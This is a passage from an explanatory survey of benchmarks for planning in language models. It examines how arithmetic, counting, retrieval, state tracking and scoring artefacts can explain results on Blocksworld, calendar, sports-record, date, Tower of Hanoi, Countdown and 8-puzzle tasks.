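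Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as changes to an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or tables. In the set where everything increases, Gemini 3 Pro found 14 shortest plans, compared with 16 in the original wording, so its selective strategy doesn't depend much on the problems being described in terms of blocks.

Their comparison with planning software needs more caution because they gave the planners 60 seconds per problem. Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes and still consider classical planners decisively better at finding optimal plans. Both conclusions can be right, since general-purpose planners quickly run out of time on towers with hundreds of blocks. But a short program written for the three easier sets could solve every problem in them by applying the clear-and-stack rule.

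### Benchmarks built on event records

Calendars and match reports resemble the depot record more than Blocksworld problems do, because the model has to extract what it needs from a list of timed entries.

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) contains three kinds of problem, written in ordinary English with all the necessary information in the prompt. In one calendar problem, Gerald is busy from 10:30 to 11:00, 12:00 to 14:00 and 14:30 to 15:00. Melissa is busy from 9:00 to 9:30, 10:00 to 11:00 and 12:30 to 16:00. The task is to find the earliest half-hour between 9:00 and 17:00 when both are free, which starts at 9:30. A program can try each slot in order and stop at the first that suits both people. Trying a slot doesn't change the situation, so by the test in the previous section the problem needs no planning.

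In meeting problems, a visitor to San Francisco wants to see as many friends as possible, and each friend is available at a certain place and time. Every visit changes where the visitor is and how much of the day is left, so with several friends the order matters. But the sample problem has only one friend, so the visitor has nothing to decide and just drives for 15 minutes and waits. In trip problems, the traveller has to order a set of cities so that a direct flight connects each one to the next.

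La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, consider all three closer to constraint satisfaction than to planning. That is right for calendars, but it undersells the other two, where each step determines which steps are possible next. Their results for models working without a planner are the most recent here:

| Problem | Best score in 2024 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Does the model have to choose actions? |
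|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 48.9% | 82.9% | 93.0% | No |
| Meeting | 47.0% | 85.3% | 84.4% | Yes, with several friends |
| Trip | 34.8% | 5.3% | 98.4% | Yes |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. Zheng and colleagues required an exact match with a reference answer, while La Malfa and colleagues had another language model judge the answers to 50 problems in each of three runs.

GPT-5.4 scores 5.3% on the trip problems, 93 percentage points below Gemini 3 Flash, but the two models probably don't differ that much in their ability to order cities. La Malfa and colleagues inspected the problems and found that the reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only for the city of departure. The sample problem asks for 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik on a 14-day trip. These stays add up to 16 days, so they fit only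 if both flight days count twice: Reykjavik from day 1 to 7, London from 7 to 10 and Bucharest from 10 to 14. If GPT-5.4 counts days as its predecessors do, its low score may reflect the counting convention more than its planning ability.

The calendar problems have faults too. Zheng and colleagues added constraints so that each problem would have a single solution, but La Malfa and colleagues found some with several valid answers. The answer sheet lists only one of them, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer.

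Sports records test aggregation over much longer lists. In *SportsMetrics*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) gave models play-by-play accounts of basketball games, with 466 entries on average, and asked for each team's statistics. In one excerpt, Detroit's players score two three-pointers and a dunk, and Chicago's Zach LaVine scores two three-pointers, so Detroit outscores Chicago 8 to 6. The model has to know which team each player belongs to and count a "28-foot three point jumper" as three points, not 28, but it doesn't have to choose any actions.

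GPT-3.5 Turbo did best, missing a team's final total by 9.45 points on average, while an early version of GPT-4 Turbo missed by 25.17. Some of that gap came from the answer format, because 79% of the forms GPT-4 Turbo returned contained zeros or empty values. Shuffling the plays leaves the totals unchanged, which confirms that the task is addition and not planning. One benchmark task with "planning" in its name has the model design a table of statistics, fill it in from the record and use it to complete a match report. Deciding what to record counts as planning only under the broadest definition.

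In a follow-up, *When Reasoning Meets Information Aggregation*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked only for each team's points in one quarter of a game. They also split the quarter into small batches, had the model score each batch and added up the results themselves. Gemini 1.5 Pro's totals were exact for 4.6% of quarters when it scored the whole quarter at once, 32.4% when it scored batches of thirty plays and 67.2% with batches of three. Its main difficulty was evidently keeping count over a long record. But its accuracy fell to 48.3% when it scored one play at a time. Hu and colleagues report that when the record is short and the instructions are long, models may overlook the record and invent points.

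Both sports studies used models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. The studies are still useful because they show that models can fail at multi-step tasks on event records when planning can't be the cause.

### Scoring well without planning

A model may have seen the test problems, or close copies of them, during training, a problem researchers call contamination. Hu and colleagues found signs of a related problem in *SportsMetrics*. When they gave players the names of science-fiction characters, every model became less accurate. They suspect that the models had been guessing scores partly from prior information about famous players. For the follow-up, they also wrote a program that generates fictional games.

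Generating new problems only partly fixes planning benchmarks, because a new Blocksworld task still resembles the many already in print. Replacing the names in a task with random ones does not fully hide the domain either. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on such tasks and found that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

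When the names were removed, Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell from 141 to 134 in the four domains it failed to recognise and from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised. If its scores had depended on recognising the domains, the first total should have fallen more than the second. Recalling a named domain therefore explains little of its success. The comparison can't exclude subtler help from training, such as practice on problems with a similar structure under other names.

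Guessing matters whenever a question has few possible answers. If a model knows the answer to a fraction *k* of yes/no questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2

so a score of 70% may mean that it knows only 40% of the answers. Unequal numbers of yes and no answers make this worse. If a third of the plans in a test were valid, a third missed the goal and a third contained an illegal move, a model that always answered "no" would score 67%. PlanBench prevents this by requiring a reason. A model that rejects a plan must name the first illegal action and a precondition that it violates, or a part of the goal that the plan misses. GPT-4's 58.6% on that task is therefore better evidence than the same score on bare yes/no questions.

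Simple rules are harder to guard against, because a model that uses one does solve the problem. In Spanner, it is enough to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate and then tighten the nuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks, while LAMA, which has to search without being told the rule, solved 15. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well in domains with such repetitive patterns. Finding the rule from a PDDL description is an achievement, and arguably a kind of planning. But once the model has the rule, it only has to apply it for the remaining hundreds of actions, so a longer task mainly tests whether the model can do this without making a mistake.

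A domain's rules can also show that a failure has little to do with planning. In Miconic, a lift can always deliver its passengers one at a time, so finding a valid plan is easy. All three planners solved every task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nine. The tasks have up to 470 passengers and the plans can exceed 1,400 actions, so the most likely cause is the length of the answer.

### What a high or low score justifies

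A high score is more informative than a low one. If a problem requires several skills, a model can solve it reliably only when all of them work, so its success rate can't exceed its success rate on any one of them:

P(solved) ≤ the smallest of P(parsing correct), P(state correct), P(actions well chosen), …

La Malfa and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash solved 99.2% of problems in Depots, a PlanBench domain about moving and stacking crates. The model must have applied whatever skills those problems need about 99% of the time. This settles most doubts about its parsing and state tracking on problems of that size, but it settles doubts about planning only if the model could not have reached its solutions through a simple rule, memory or a lucky guess.

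A high score on new problems, with an independent checker, shows that a model can produce valid plans for problems of that kind and size. Showing that it plans by looking ahead requires problems on which the known shortcuts give a wrong or needlessly long answer. Of the tests above, Bohnet and colleagues' set with two goal blocks per tower comes closest to meeting this requirement, and the model tested on it did poorly.

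A low score doesn't show which skill is weak, so GPT-5.4's recent results on PlanBench don't prove that even new models can't plan. Working alone, the model solved 21.3% of the problems in Depots, 49.3% in Logistics, 33.3% in Mystery Blocksworld (an obfuscated version of Blocksworld) and 7.3% in an obfuscated version of Logistics.

Other results in the same study make that conclusion doubtful. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model from the same developer, averaged 76.6% on the four domains, compared with about 28% for GPT-5.4. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate the problems into PDDL, with up to four rounds of refinement, and used a planner for the search, scores rose to 90% in Depots and 100% in the other three. GPT-5.4 could evidently describe the problems formally, so parsing was probably not the main obstacle.

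Scoring errors probably don't explain the gap between the two OpenAI models, because Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% or more in all four domains under the same judge. The judge was a language model that compared each plan with a reference answer, and it may still have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference. When it marked the same answers three times, its totals for GPT-5.4 working alone varied by 6.8 percentage points on average. The other possible causes are the choice of actions, state tracking and the amount of reasoning GPT-5.4 did before it answered. Running both OpenAI models again with the same allowance of reasoning would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in reasoning.

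## Experiments that separate planning from arithmetic and counting

Researchers can check whether arithmetic explains a low planning score by testing the arithmetic separately, or by doing the sums for the model and seeing whether the score rises. Recent experiments have tried both. They show that arithmetic and counting can cause failures on tasks that look like planning, but also that it is hard to attribute a particular failure to either one.

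### Deadline questions without a choice

Gaere and von Wangenheim (2026), in *PRIMETIME*, wrote a program that generates three kinds of task about dates:

- **Translation** tests parsing. The model rewrites a date such as "Feb/Sun 26th,7111 ,1 AM 45" in a standard format. The dates are so untidy that the best of six date-parsing libraries read only 36% of them correctly.
- **Add-250** tests arithmetic. The date is already in the standard format, and the model adds 250 days to it.
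- **Event Planning** combines the two in a yes/no question. In one example, a user needs 250 days to prepare for an event on 27 August 2028 and starts on 2 January. The preparation would end on 8 September, so the answer is "no".

Event Planning doesn't require planning, because the question fixes the job, its length and its starting date, so the model has no actions to choose between. A short program can answer every question by parsing the two dates, adding 250 days to the first and comparing the result with the second, so even a perfect score would be no evidence that a model can plan.

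The task is still useful because it shows how a model can fail a "planning" question for reasons other than poor planning. Gaere and von Wangenheim gave each commercial model 100 questions per prompt and ran each test only once because of the cost. They balanced the correct answers between yes and no, so guessing scores 50% on average. Some prompts asked for the answer directly, some included worked examples and some asked the model to reason step by step. The ranges below show how much the scores varied between prompts.

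| Model | Parsing dates | Adding 250 days | Combined task, reasoning not requested | Combined task, reasoning requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89–98% | 88–97% | 60–71% | 75–86% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89–94% | 91–95% | 98–100% | 97–100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not tested | 24–100% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 54–68% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 70–92% | 67–85% | 50–62% | 98–99% |
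| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81–90% | 57–95% | 49–50% | 96–98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80–86% | 39–80% | 48–51% | 47–49% |

With 100 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so small differences in the table mean little. But Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 54–68% to 100% when only the prompt changed, which is far too large a jump to be chance. Reasoning only helped the model parse, add and compare, though a researcher who relied on the task's name might conclude that it had made the model able to plan.

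The prompts don't control the amount of reasoning equally well for every company's models. Gaere and von Wangenheim found that Anthropic's models wrote out their working only when asked, Google's did so even when asked for a direct answer, and OpenAI's never showed working in the reply. The "not requested" column therefore compares models that may have reasoned at length with models that hardly reasoned.

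Claude Sonnet 4's scores without requested reasoning (50%, 49%, 50%, 50% and 50%) are also too consistent for random guessing. A model that guessed at random on each question would usually score several points above or below 50%, and would come within one point of it on five prompts in a row less than once in a thousand tries. A model that gave nearly the same answer to every question would produce this pattern. If Claude Sonnet 4 did so, we can learn almost nothing about its arithmetic from those scores.

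### What the component scores leave unexplained

GPT-5 parses and adds well, yet does poorly when it has to do both. Suppose it performed at its worst measured level on each component, with 89% of dates parsed correctly and 88% of additions right. The combined question involves two dates and one addition, so if errors are independent, the chance of getting all three right is

0.89 × 0.89 × 0.88 ≈ 0.70

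If the model guessed whenever it made a parsing or addition error, it would score 0.70 + 0.30/2, or about 85%. It actually scored 60–71% when the prompt didn't request reasoning, so the measured rates of parsing and addition errors can't fully explain the shortfall.

Difficulty comparing dates is one possible explanation for the models' errors. Gaere and von Wangenheim acknowledge that they never tested whether the models could tell which of two dates comes first, although their generator could easily be extended to do so. GPT-5 would probably do well on such a test, but researchers can't rule out this explanation without running it. They could also supply the finishing date and leave only the comparison to the model.

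Missing answers are another possible explanation. The experiment limited replies to 3,000 tokens, and a reasoning model that reached the limit before answering was probably marked wrong. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, scored only 32% with one prompt. Guessing would very rarely produce a score this low on 100 balanced questions, so the model was almost certainly either systematically wrong or failing to give usable answers. Counting the replies without a "yes" or "no" would help show whether missing answers lowered its score, and GPT-5's too.

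Gemini 3 Flash has the opposite pattern. With one prompt that included worked examples, it got only 24% of the additions right, but it never scored below 99% on the combined task. A model can't solve a problem more often than it succeeds at any skill the problem requires, so the combined task probably doesn't require exact addition. Eight months never contain more than 245 days, and the time from 2 January to 27 August is less than eight months. A model can therefore reject the deadline in the example without working out the finishing date.

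A better test would vary the gap between the finishing date and the deadline. A model that estimates should do well when the gap is a month and drop towards 50% when it is a day, while a model that adds exactly should do equally well on both. With such close deadlines, the question would also need to specify whether the starting date counts as the first day. In another of Gaere and von Wangenheim's examples, 250 days of preparation start on 14 April 2034 for an event on 30 November. They say that the preparation would end 19 days late, which is right if 14 April counts as the first day. Otherwise it would end on 20 December, 20 days late. This makes no difference to the answer here, but it would if the deadline were 19 December.

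### What small models can learn

Gaere and von Wangenheim also fine-tuned small Qwen 2.5 models, training them further on examples of the combined task. Four models already trained to follow instructions, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), reached 99.3%. Three models without that earlier training peaked between 59% and 65%.

The successful models can't have learned to plan from this task, because it contains nothing to plan. They may not even have learned general date arithmetic, since every question used 250 days and all dates fell between 2027 and 2036. Those ten years contain 3,653 days, so a million training questions average more than 270 per possible starting date. A model could learn roughly which deadlines are too early for each starting date.

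Gaere and von Wangenheim's experiments on addition alone suggest that the learned skill can be narrow. After training on a million examples, a model with half a billion parameters could add any number of days from 1 to 250 with 99.9% accuracy, but only 12.3% when the range was 1 to 10,000. Accuracy also fell from 93.5% for 1 to 1,000 days to 20.0% for 1,001 to 2,000, although both ranges contain a thousand values. So for wide ranges, the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the model learns the operation itself and that moving a range to higher numbers makes no difference.

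To turn a deadline question into a test of planning, a researcher has to leave out the length of the job and let it depend on a choice. The depot allows a matched pair:

- The work takes 21 minutes and starts at 09:25. Will it be finished by 09:50?
- Each move takes 7 minutes and the work starts at 09:25. Can the workers stack A on B on C by 09:50?

Both questions end with the same addition and comparison. A model that reliably answers the first but fails the second has trouble with a step before the addition, such as working out where the crates are or choosing the moves. The researcher should also ask for the moves, since a model can reach "yes" on the second question by counting misplaced crates.

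### Taking the sums out of the Tower of Hanoi

Testing a component separately shows whether a model can perform it, but not whether it caused a failure elsewhere. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) looked for the cause more directly. They took a network that was failing at the Tower of Hanoi and removed the need for arithmetic.

This is the earlier depot problem in which no crate may go on a smaller one, with discs instead of crates and three pegs instead of bays. A well-known recursive algorithm solves it. To move *n* discs, it moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disc to its destination, then the *n* − 1 discs onto the largest. It moves each smaller stack the same way, down to single discs.

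Futuhi and Sturtevant trained a network with 10.8 million parameters from scratch on the steps of this algorithm. The network has the same basic design as a language model but is thousands of times smaller than most of the models discussed so far. At each step it receives one instruction from a numbered list. If the instruction is to move one disc, the network outputs the move. If the instruction covers several discs, the network breaks it into three simpler instructions, writes them into the next free places on the list and outputs the number of the place to read next.

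For three discs, the list starts with one instruction in place 0. The network puts its replacements in places 1, 2 and 3, names place 3 as the next to read and records that place 4 is now the first free one. Most of the arithmetic consists of small additions like these. The numbers get large, however, because a puzzle with *n* discs takes

3 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2

steps, including those that only break up an instruction. This comes to 10 steps for three discs and 49,150 for fifteen, so the network has to work with five-digit places.

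To test how well the network handled instructions it had not been trained on, Futuhi and Sturtevant left a random share of the examples out of its training. They tested it on puzzles with 1 to 15 discs and averaged the results over five runs. The network solved 92% of the puzzles when they left out 5% of the examples, and 41% when they left out half.

Larger puzzles were not always harder for the network. In one run with half the examples missing, it failed with four discs but solved the puzzle with eleven, which takes 3,070 steps. In a run with 30% missing, it failed with 11, 12 and 13 discs at steps 1,537, 1,538 and 1,539. Given the algorithm's layout, each of these steps is about where the first 10-disc subproblem ends and the second begins. This suggests that the network failed on a particular kind of instruction, whatever the size of the puzzle. Futuhi and Sturtevant inspected the failures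 and found that most involved disc numbers or list places absent from training. The network typically miscalculated which place to use next.

They then removed the arithmetic by having the network write expressions such as "next free place + 2", whose values ordinary software calculated. The success rate reached 100% for every number of discs.

The 41% and 100% results are not directly comparable, because Futuhi and Sturtevant added training examples as needed to keep success at 100% instead of leaving out a fixed share. Replacing numbers with symbols also made the task much smaller. Each symbolic instruction moves either one disc or a stack, and there are six ways to choose a starting peg and a destination from three pegs. Each disc number can therefore appear in at most 12 different instructions, which makes at most 180 for fifteen discs. Training can include nearly all of them. With the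 original numbering, a single fifteen-disc puzzle takes 49,150 numbered steps.

A different version of the experiment gives better evidence. Futuhi and Sturtevant replaced the numbered list with a stack, from which the network always reads the top instruction, so it no longer needed to calculate places. They left out 15% of the distinct examples, and the network solved every puzzle from 1 to 20 discs. In one run of the numbered version with 15% left out, it had solved 13 of 15 puzzles. The network could evidently handle new instructions without the numbering.

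These results are good evidence that bookkeeping arithmetic caused most of the original failures. They don't show that the network can plan by look-ahead, because it only had to execute a learned algorithm that dictates every move. They also don't show how much arithmetic matters in large language models, which have seen far more numbers in training. When Futuhi and Sturtevant trained similar networks on Blocksworld, replacing just one block's number with a number absent from training made the procedure fail.

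### Counting on its own

Many questions about event records involve counting, such as how many deliveries arrived before noon or how many moves a plan contains. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested a very simple form of counting. They gave a model increasingly long rows of identical items, such as the letter a repeated with commas in between, and asked how many items each row contained. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact answer more often than not.

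Among 205 models, the median counting limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 and Claude Fable 5 to 317. Accuracy stayed close to 100% up to about the limit, then collapsed over a short range of lengths. From the oldest group of models to the newest, the median limit rose by a factor of only 1.6, while the amount of text that models can accept grew about 80-fold.

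A failure to count a long row might only reflect trouble with long inputs or with many steps in sequence, so Dai and Fan also ran control tasks. In a pointer chain, the model performs a series of lookups in which each entry gives the location of the next. In the sequential controls, the model tracks a stream of updates or the changing state of a simple machine. Three models handled these tasks at loads up to several times their counting capacity, so neither input length nor the number of steps can fully explain why they lost count.

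Reasoning didn't help much with counting either. Across the 77 tested models that could run with reasoning on or off, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Dai and Fan explain this by the lack of landmarks. A model can write "37 so far", but if every item looks the same, it can't tell from its note where to resume.

This explanation also means that the result applies less directly to event records, which usually have landmarks. In the depot example, a model can write "after 09:12, two crates" and resume the count at the 09:20 entry. A limit of 50 identical letters therefore does not imply a limit of 50 deliveries. The limit also depends on the material. One leading model counted 89 letters when commas separated them but only 19 when section signs (§) did.

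Dai and Fan ran a test that more closely resembles reading event records, using six models with publicly available weights. The models had to count one kind of item in a row that also contained others, like counting the deliveries to bay 1 in a record of the whole depot. When they had to answer immediately, they were right between 10% and 48% of the time, even though the counts were well below their limits for identical items. If a planning question relied on such a count, a model would often miscount before it evaluated any action. Models might do much better if they could reason before answering and the records had clear timestamps.

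### Why separate tests can mislead

Measuring components one at a time assumes that a model performs each equally well when it does several at once. Dai and Fan tested this by giving two models a second task while they counted. To check whether longer prompts caused any drop in counting capacity, they also used control prompts of similar length with little or no extra work. Counting capacity with these prompts was 90–103% of its normal level.

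The only clear evidence that a second task interferes with counting comes from Claude Sonnet 5 following a pointer chain, which reduced its counting capacity to 67% of normal in all five repetitions. When the second task was applying a rule to a grid of digits, the model kept 89% of its counting capacity but solved the grid problem only 65% of the time. The grid task reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's counting capacity to 81%, but this was not clearly different from the 91% it kept with the matching control.

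Such interference could help explain why GPT-5 does worse on the combined date task than its component scores predict, though nobody has tested that. If a model passes separate control tests for counting and rearrangement but fails a problem that involves both, the combination may have caused the failure. A fairer control would keep the planning problem in the prompt and supply its solution, so that the model reads the same material but only has to count.

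Dai and Fan also compared counting capacity with scores on other benchmarks, including the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Across 24 models, counting capacity still correlated strongly with this horizon (0.74) after they controlled for general capability. Counting involves no choice of action, so the correlation suggests that success on long tasks may depend partly on something other than planning.

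The correlation alone is weak support for that idea. It was the strongest found in a search of 66 benchmarks, and although it passed a statistical correction for the search, 24 models is a small sample. Dai and Fan could not establish that adding counting capacity to a general measure of capability improved predictions of the horizon for new models. They state that they have not shown counting to be either necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

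### Sums by group

Tasks based on bank records often require a total for each group, which is harder than a single sum. Given a list of transactions, a model may have to calculate how much the customer spent on each of food, rent and travel. The basketball task described earlier is similar, with the two teams as the groups, and neither task involves planning.

A low score on such a task could come from addition or from putting transactions in the wrong group. Researchers can separate the two by changing the number of groups while keeping the same transactions. A list of *n* transactions in *g* groups takes

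*n* − *g*

additions, since the first transaction in each group needs none. Thirty transactions take 29 additions if they all belong to one group and 25 if they fall into five. If a model makes more mistakes with five groups, the number of additions can't be the reason. It is more likely to be sorting the transactions wrongly or mixing up the running totals.

The researcher can vary the sizes of the amounts separately. If every transaction is for £1, the sums become counts, and carrying digits or aligning decimal points can no longer cause errors. If the researcher instead sorts the list by category without changing the amounts, the model has less sorting to do but still has to do the same additions. A task like this is a good control for a budgeting problem in which the model must decide what to buy, because both can use the same record.

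### Countdown, where sums are the actions

In the tasks so far, arithmetic is separate from the choice of actions, or a researcher can separate it. But in Countdown, a puzzle named after a British television programme, every action is an arithmetic operation. In a simple version, the player gets a few whole numbers and has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. Every result must be a positive whole number.

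In classical planning terms, a state is the set of numbers still available. An action replaces two of them with the result of a calculation, and the goal is to have only the target left. Arithmetic is therefore the transition function. A model that computes 7 × 3 as 24 predicts the wrong next state, so it may choose the wrong action.

The operations that the puzzle allows affect whether it is a planning problem. If players can only add and subtract, solving it means putting a plus or minus sign in front of each number, and the order of the decisions hardly matters. Such a puzzle is closer to constraint satisfaction by the test that Katz and colleagues propose. Multiplication makes order important. For example, subtracting 2 from 7 and then multiplying by 3 gives 15, but multiplying 2 by 3 and then subtracting the result from 7 gives 1.

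A larger set of numbers makes the search harder, but it also adds more calculations. Two numbers can produce at most four results (a sum, a difference, a product and, if the division is exact, a quotient), so with *n* numbers there are at most

2ⁿ⁻¹ × *n*! × (*n* − 1)!

sequences of actions, where *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*. The limit is 48 for three numbers and 2,764,800 for six. The six-number puzzle also takes five calculations instead of two, so a lower score could come from either the search or the sums.

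Changing only the target avoids this problem. With the numbers 2, 3 and 7, there are 31 legal sequences of two calculations. One simple greedy rule is to make the number closest to the target at each step. The table compares three targets.

| Target | Sequences that reach it | Example solution | What the greedy rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 of 31 | 2 × 7 = 14, then 14 + 3 = 17 | Makes 14, then reaches 17 |
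| 15 | 1 of 31 | 7 − 2 = 5, then 5 × 3 = 15 | Makes 14, then can only reach 11, 17 or 42 |
| 8 | 4 of 31 | 3 + 7 = 10, then 10 − 2 = 8 | Makes 9, then can only reach 3, 6, 12 or 27 |

Targets 17 and 15 each have a single solution, which uses one multiplication and one small addition or subtraction. But the solution for 15 starts by making 5, which is further from the target than the 7 already available. If a model succeeds on many targets like 17 and fails on many like 15, it is probably choosing its steps greedily, since the arithmetic is about equally easy for both.

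The greedy rule fails on both 15 and 8, but picking one of the 31 sequences at random would succeed 13% of the time with 8 and only 3% with 15. A model that makes a few attempts without looking ahead should therefore do better on targets like 8, while a model that examines every sequence before answering should do equally well on both.

A researcher can test the model's arithmetic by supplying the steps and asking for the result, with a prompt such as "Subtract 2 from 7, then multiply by 3." Giving the model a calculator that performs one requested calculation at a time can prevent arithmetic errors in the full puzzle. Printing the outcomes of all 31 sequences in the prompt would help too much, because the model could find the target in the list and copy the steps beside it.

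Three numbers are enough to illustrate the method but too few for a serious test, because a reasoning model can write out all 31 sequences. That would count as look-ahead, but it would reveal little about how the model plans when it can't try every sequence. Using six numbers between 1 and 10, with a rule that no result may exceed 100, would keep each calculation easy and still leave far more sequences than a model could list. The researcher could then use a program to find targets with the same number of solutions, including some that the greedy rule can reach and some that it can't.

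## Experiments that separate planning from retrieval and state tracking

A model with a calculator can still read the wrong entry or lose track of which crate is where. To test whether such errors explain poor planning scores, researchers have supplied the plan, the legal moves or the current state and checked which errors remained. It is hard to supply this information without also altering the planning, as happened in experiments with the 8-puzzle and Sokoban.

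### Carrying out a supplied plan

In the summing task of Sinha and colleagues, the model looks up words in a dictionary of 100 entries and keeps a running total of their values, which range from −99 to 99. Each turn contains one or more words. If the first turn contains "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the answer is 57. If the second contains "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the answer is −39.

A wrong answer here can't be a planning failure, even under Sinha and colleagues' own broad definition of planning, because the list of words determines which values to look up and in what order, and the instructions specify what to do with them. A short program that can only read a table and add would get every answer right. Giving the model one word per turn removes even the decision of how to organise the adding, which it might arguably still face when given fifty words at once.

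Sinha and colleagues ran the one-word version 100 times on each of seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered without reasoning first. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Since the prompt supplied all the knowledge and nearly all the models got the first turn right, the extra parameters must have made them more reliable at repeating a step they could already do.

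To find the source of the errors, they also tested parts of the task separately:

| Task | What the model does at each turn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup only | Gives the value of one word | Nearly perfect |
| Addition only | Adds two numbers | Nearly perfect |
| Running total without lookup | Adds a given number to its last total | Slow decline |
| Full task | Looks up a value and adds it to its last total | Faster decline |

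They conclude that the main difficulty is managing the state, which here is a single number. The table only partly supports this. Performance was noticeably better on the running total without lookup than on the full task, so having to look something up at the same time also lowers performance, even though lookup alone is easy. The addition control may also have been too easy. After 100 turns the total is typically several hundred above or below zero, and unless the control used numbers that large, harder sums could account for some of the decline.

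### A model's own earlier mistakes

The models also became less accurate at individual turns as a run went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even when that total was already wrong, so the decline was not just an early mistake carrying forward.

The decline in accuracy could come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any remaining decline had to come from length. Smaller models still got worse, but three models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell further, and it fell in the largest models too. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning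 for this effect, in which mistakes in a model's history make it more likely to make another.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, may make a model less likely to continue whatever pattern is in its context. The conversation also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have worked out each answer afresh. Chain-of-thought prompting did not prevent the problem in the Gemma 3 models, and telling models to check their previous total had mixed results. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but only because the last total contains everything the model needs. In the depot example, deleting the 09:05 entry would remove the information needed to locate crate A.

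Even with reasoning, models differed widely in how much they could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words that each model could sum with at least 80% accuracy. The results were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though these models are now a year or more old. GPT-5 summed 18 times as many words as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a task that required no planning, so a benchmark with plans of several hundred steps would have ranked the two partly by execution.

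A network could in principle add a list of numbers all at once, and a future model might learn to. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrices, whose product depends on their order. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but all of them got much further with it.

Sinha and colleagues also argue that a model that follows the right plan for many steps of a puzzle before going wrong must have known the plan and failed to execute it. This is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi, where the same procedure works throughout, but in other puzzles the early steps may have been easier.

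Planning and execution are also harder to separate in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents and estimated that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. One category they counted was overlong or illogical plans that followed from earlier errors, which are failures of both planning and execution.

### The 8-puzzle with the legal moves supplied

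Schepanowski and Ling's *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* tries to remove part of the state tracking from the 8-puzzle and test whether models can still search for a solution.

They sorted random puzzles into five bands by the length of the shortest solution, which is never more than 31 moves, and used ten from each. Four models attempted all 50 puzzles with three different prompts. The first prompt gave only the rules, and the second added three worked examples with the board written out after every move. The third showed the same three examples solved by a simple search that scores each board by how far its tiles are from their goal positions.

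When a model failed, it got up to three more attempts, starting from the last valid board it had reached. One condition gave no explanation of the failure. Another identified the error, such as which move was illegal. The condition with the most detailed feedback also gave the number of moves the shortest solution would take.

| Model | Best score, first attempt | Best score, with further attempts | Legal moves supplied |
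|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% | 68% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the first attempt, Gemini and Llama failed mostly by making illegal moves. GPT-5-mini also made one in a run where its first 13 moves were legal and put tiles 1 to 5 in place. It then tried to slide the 6 into the empty square from the opposite side of the board. Its moves had been sensible until it lost track of a tile.

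GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% with the search examples and the most generous feedback. Its solutions averaged 49 moves when 21 would have been enough, and took 24 minutes each. The gain is hard to interpret because every restart gave the model another attempt, let it keep its progress and corrected any error in the board state it was using. Gemini and GPT-5-mini both reached 18% without any explanation of their errors, so the explanations added little for them. Restarting some runs from the original puzzle would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra attempts alone.

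In the last condition, Schepanowski and Ling gave the models the current board, a list of the legal moves and the previous move. The model picked one move, a program applied it, and this repeated for up to 50 moves. No model solved a puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually kept moving tiles until it reached the limit. It made about 47 legal moves on average, which brought the tiles a total of only about six squares closer to their places.

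Schepanowski and Ling see this as evidence of weak planning, since the models no longer had to work out which moves were legal. But supplying the legal moves should not by itself make a puzzle harder, so other changes must have contributed to GPT-5-Thinking's drop from solving 30% of the puzzles to solving none. The model now had to commit to one move at a time and was not shown earlier boards from the run, although revisiting one ended the run.

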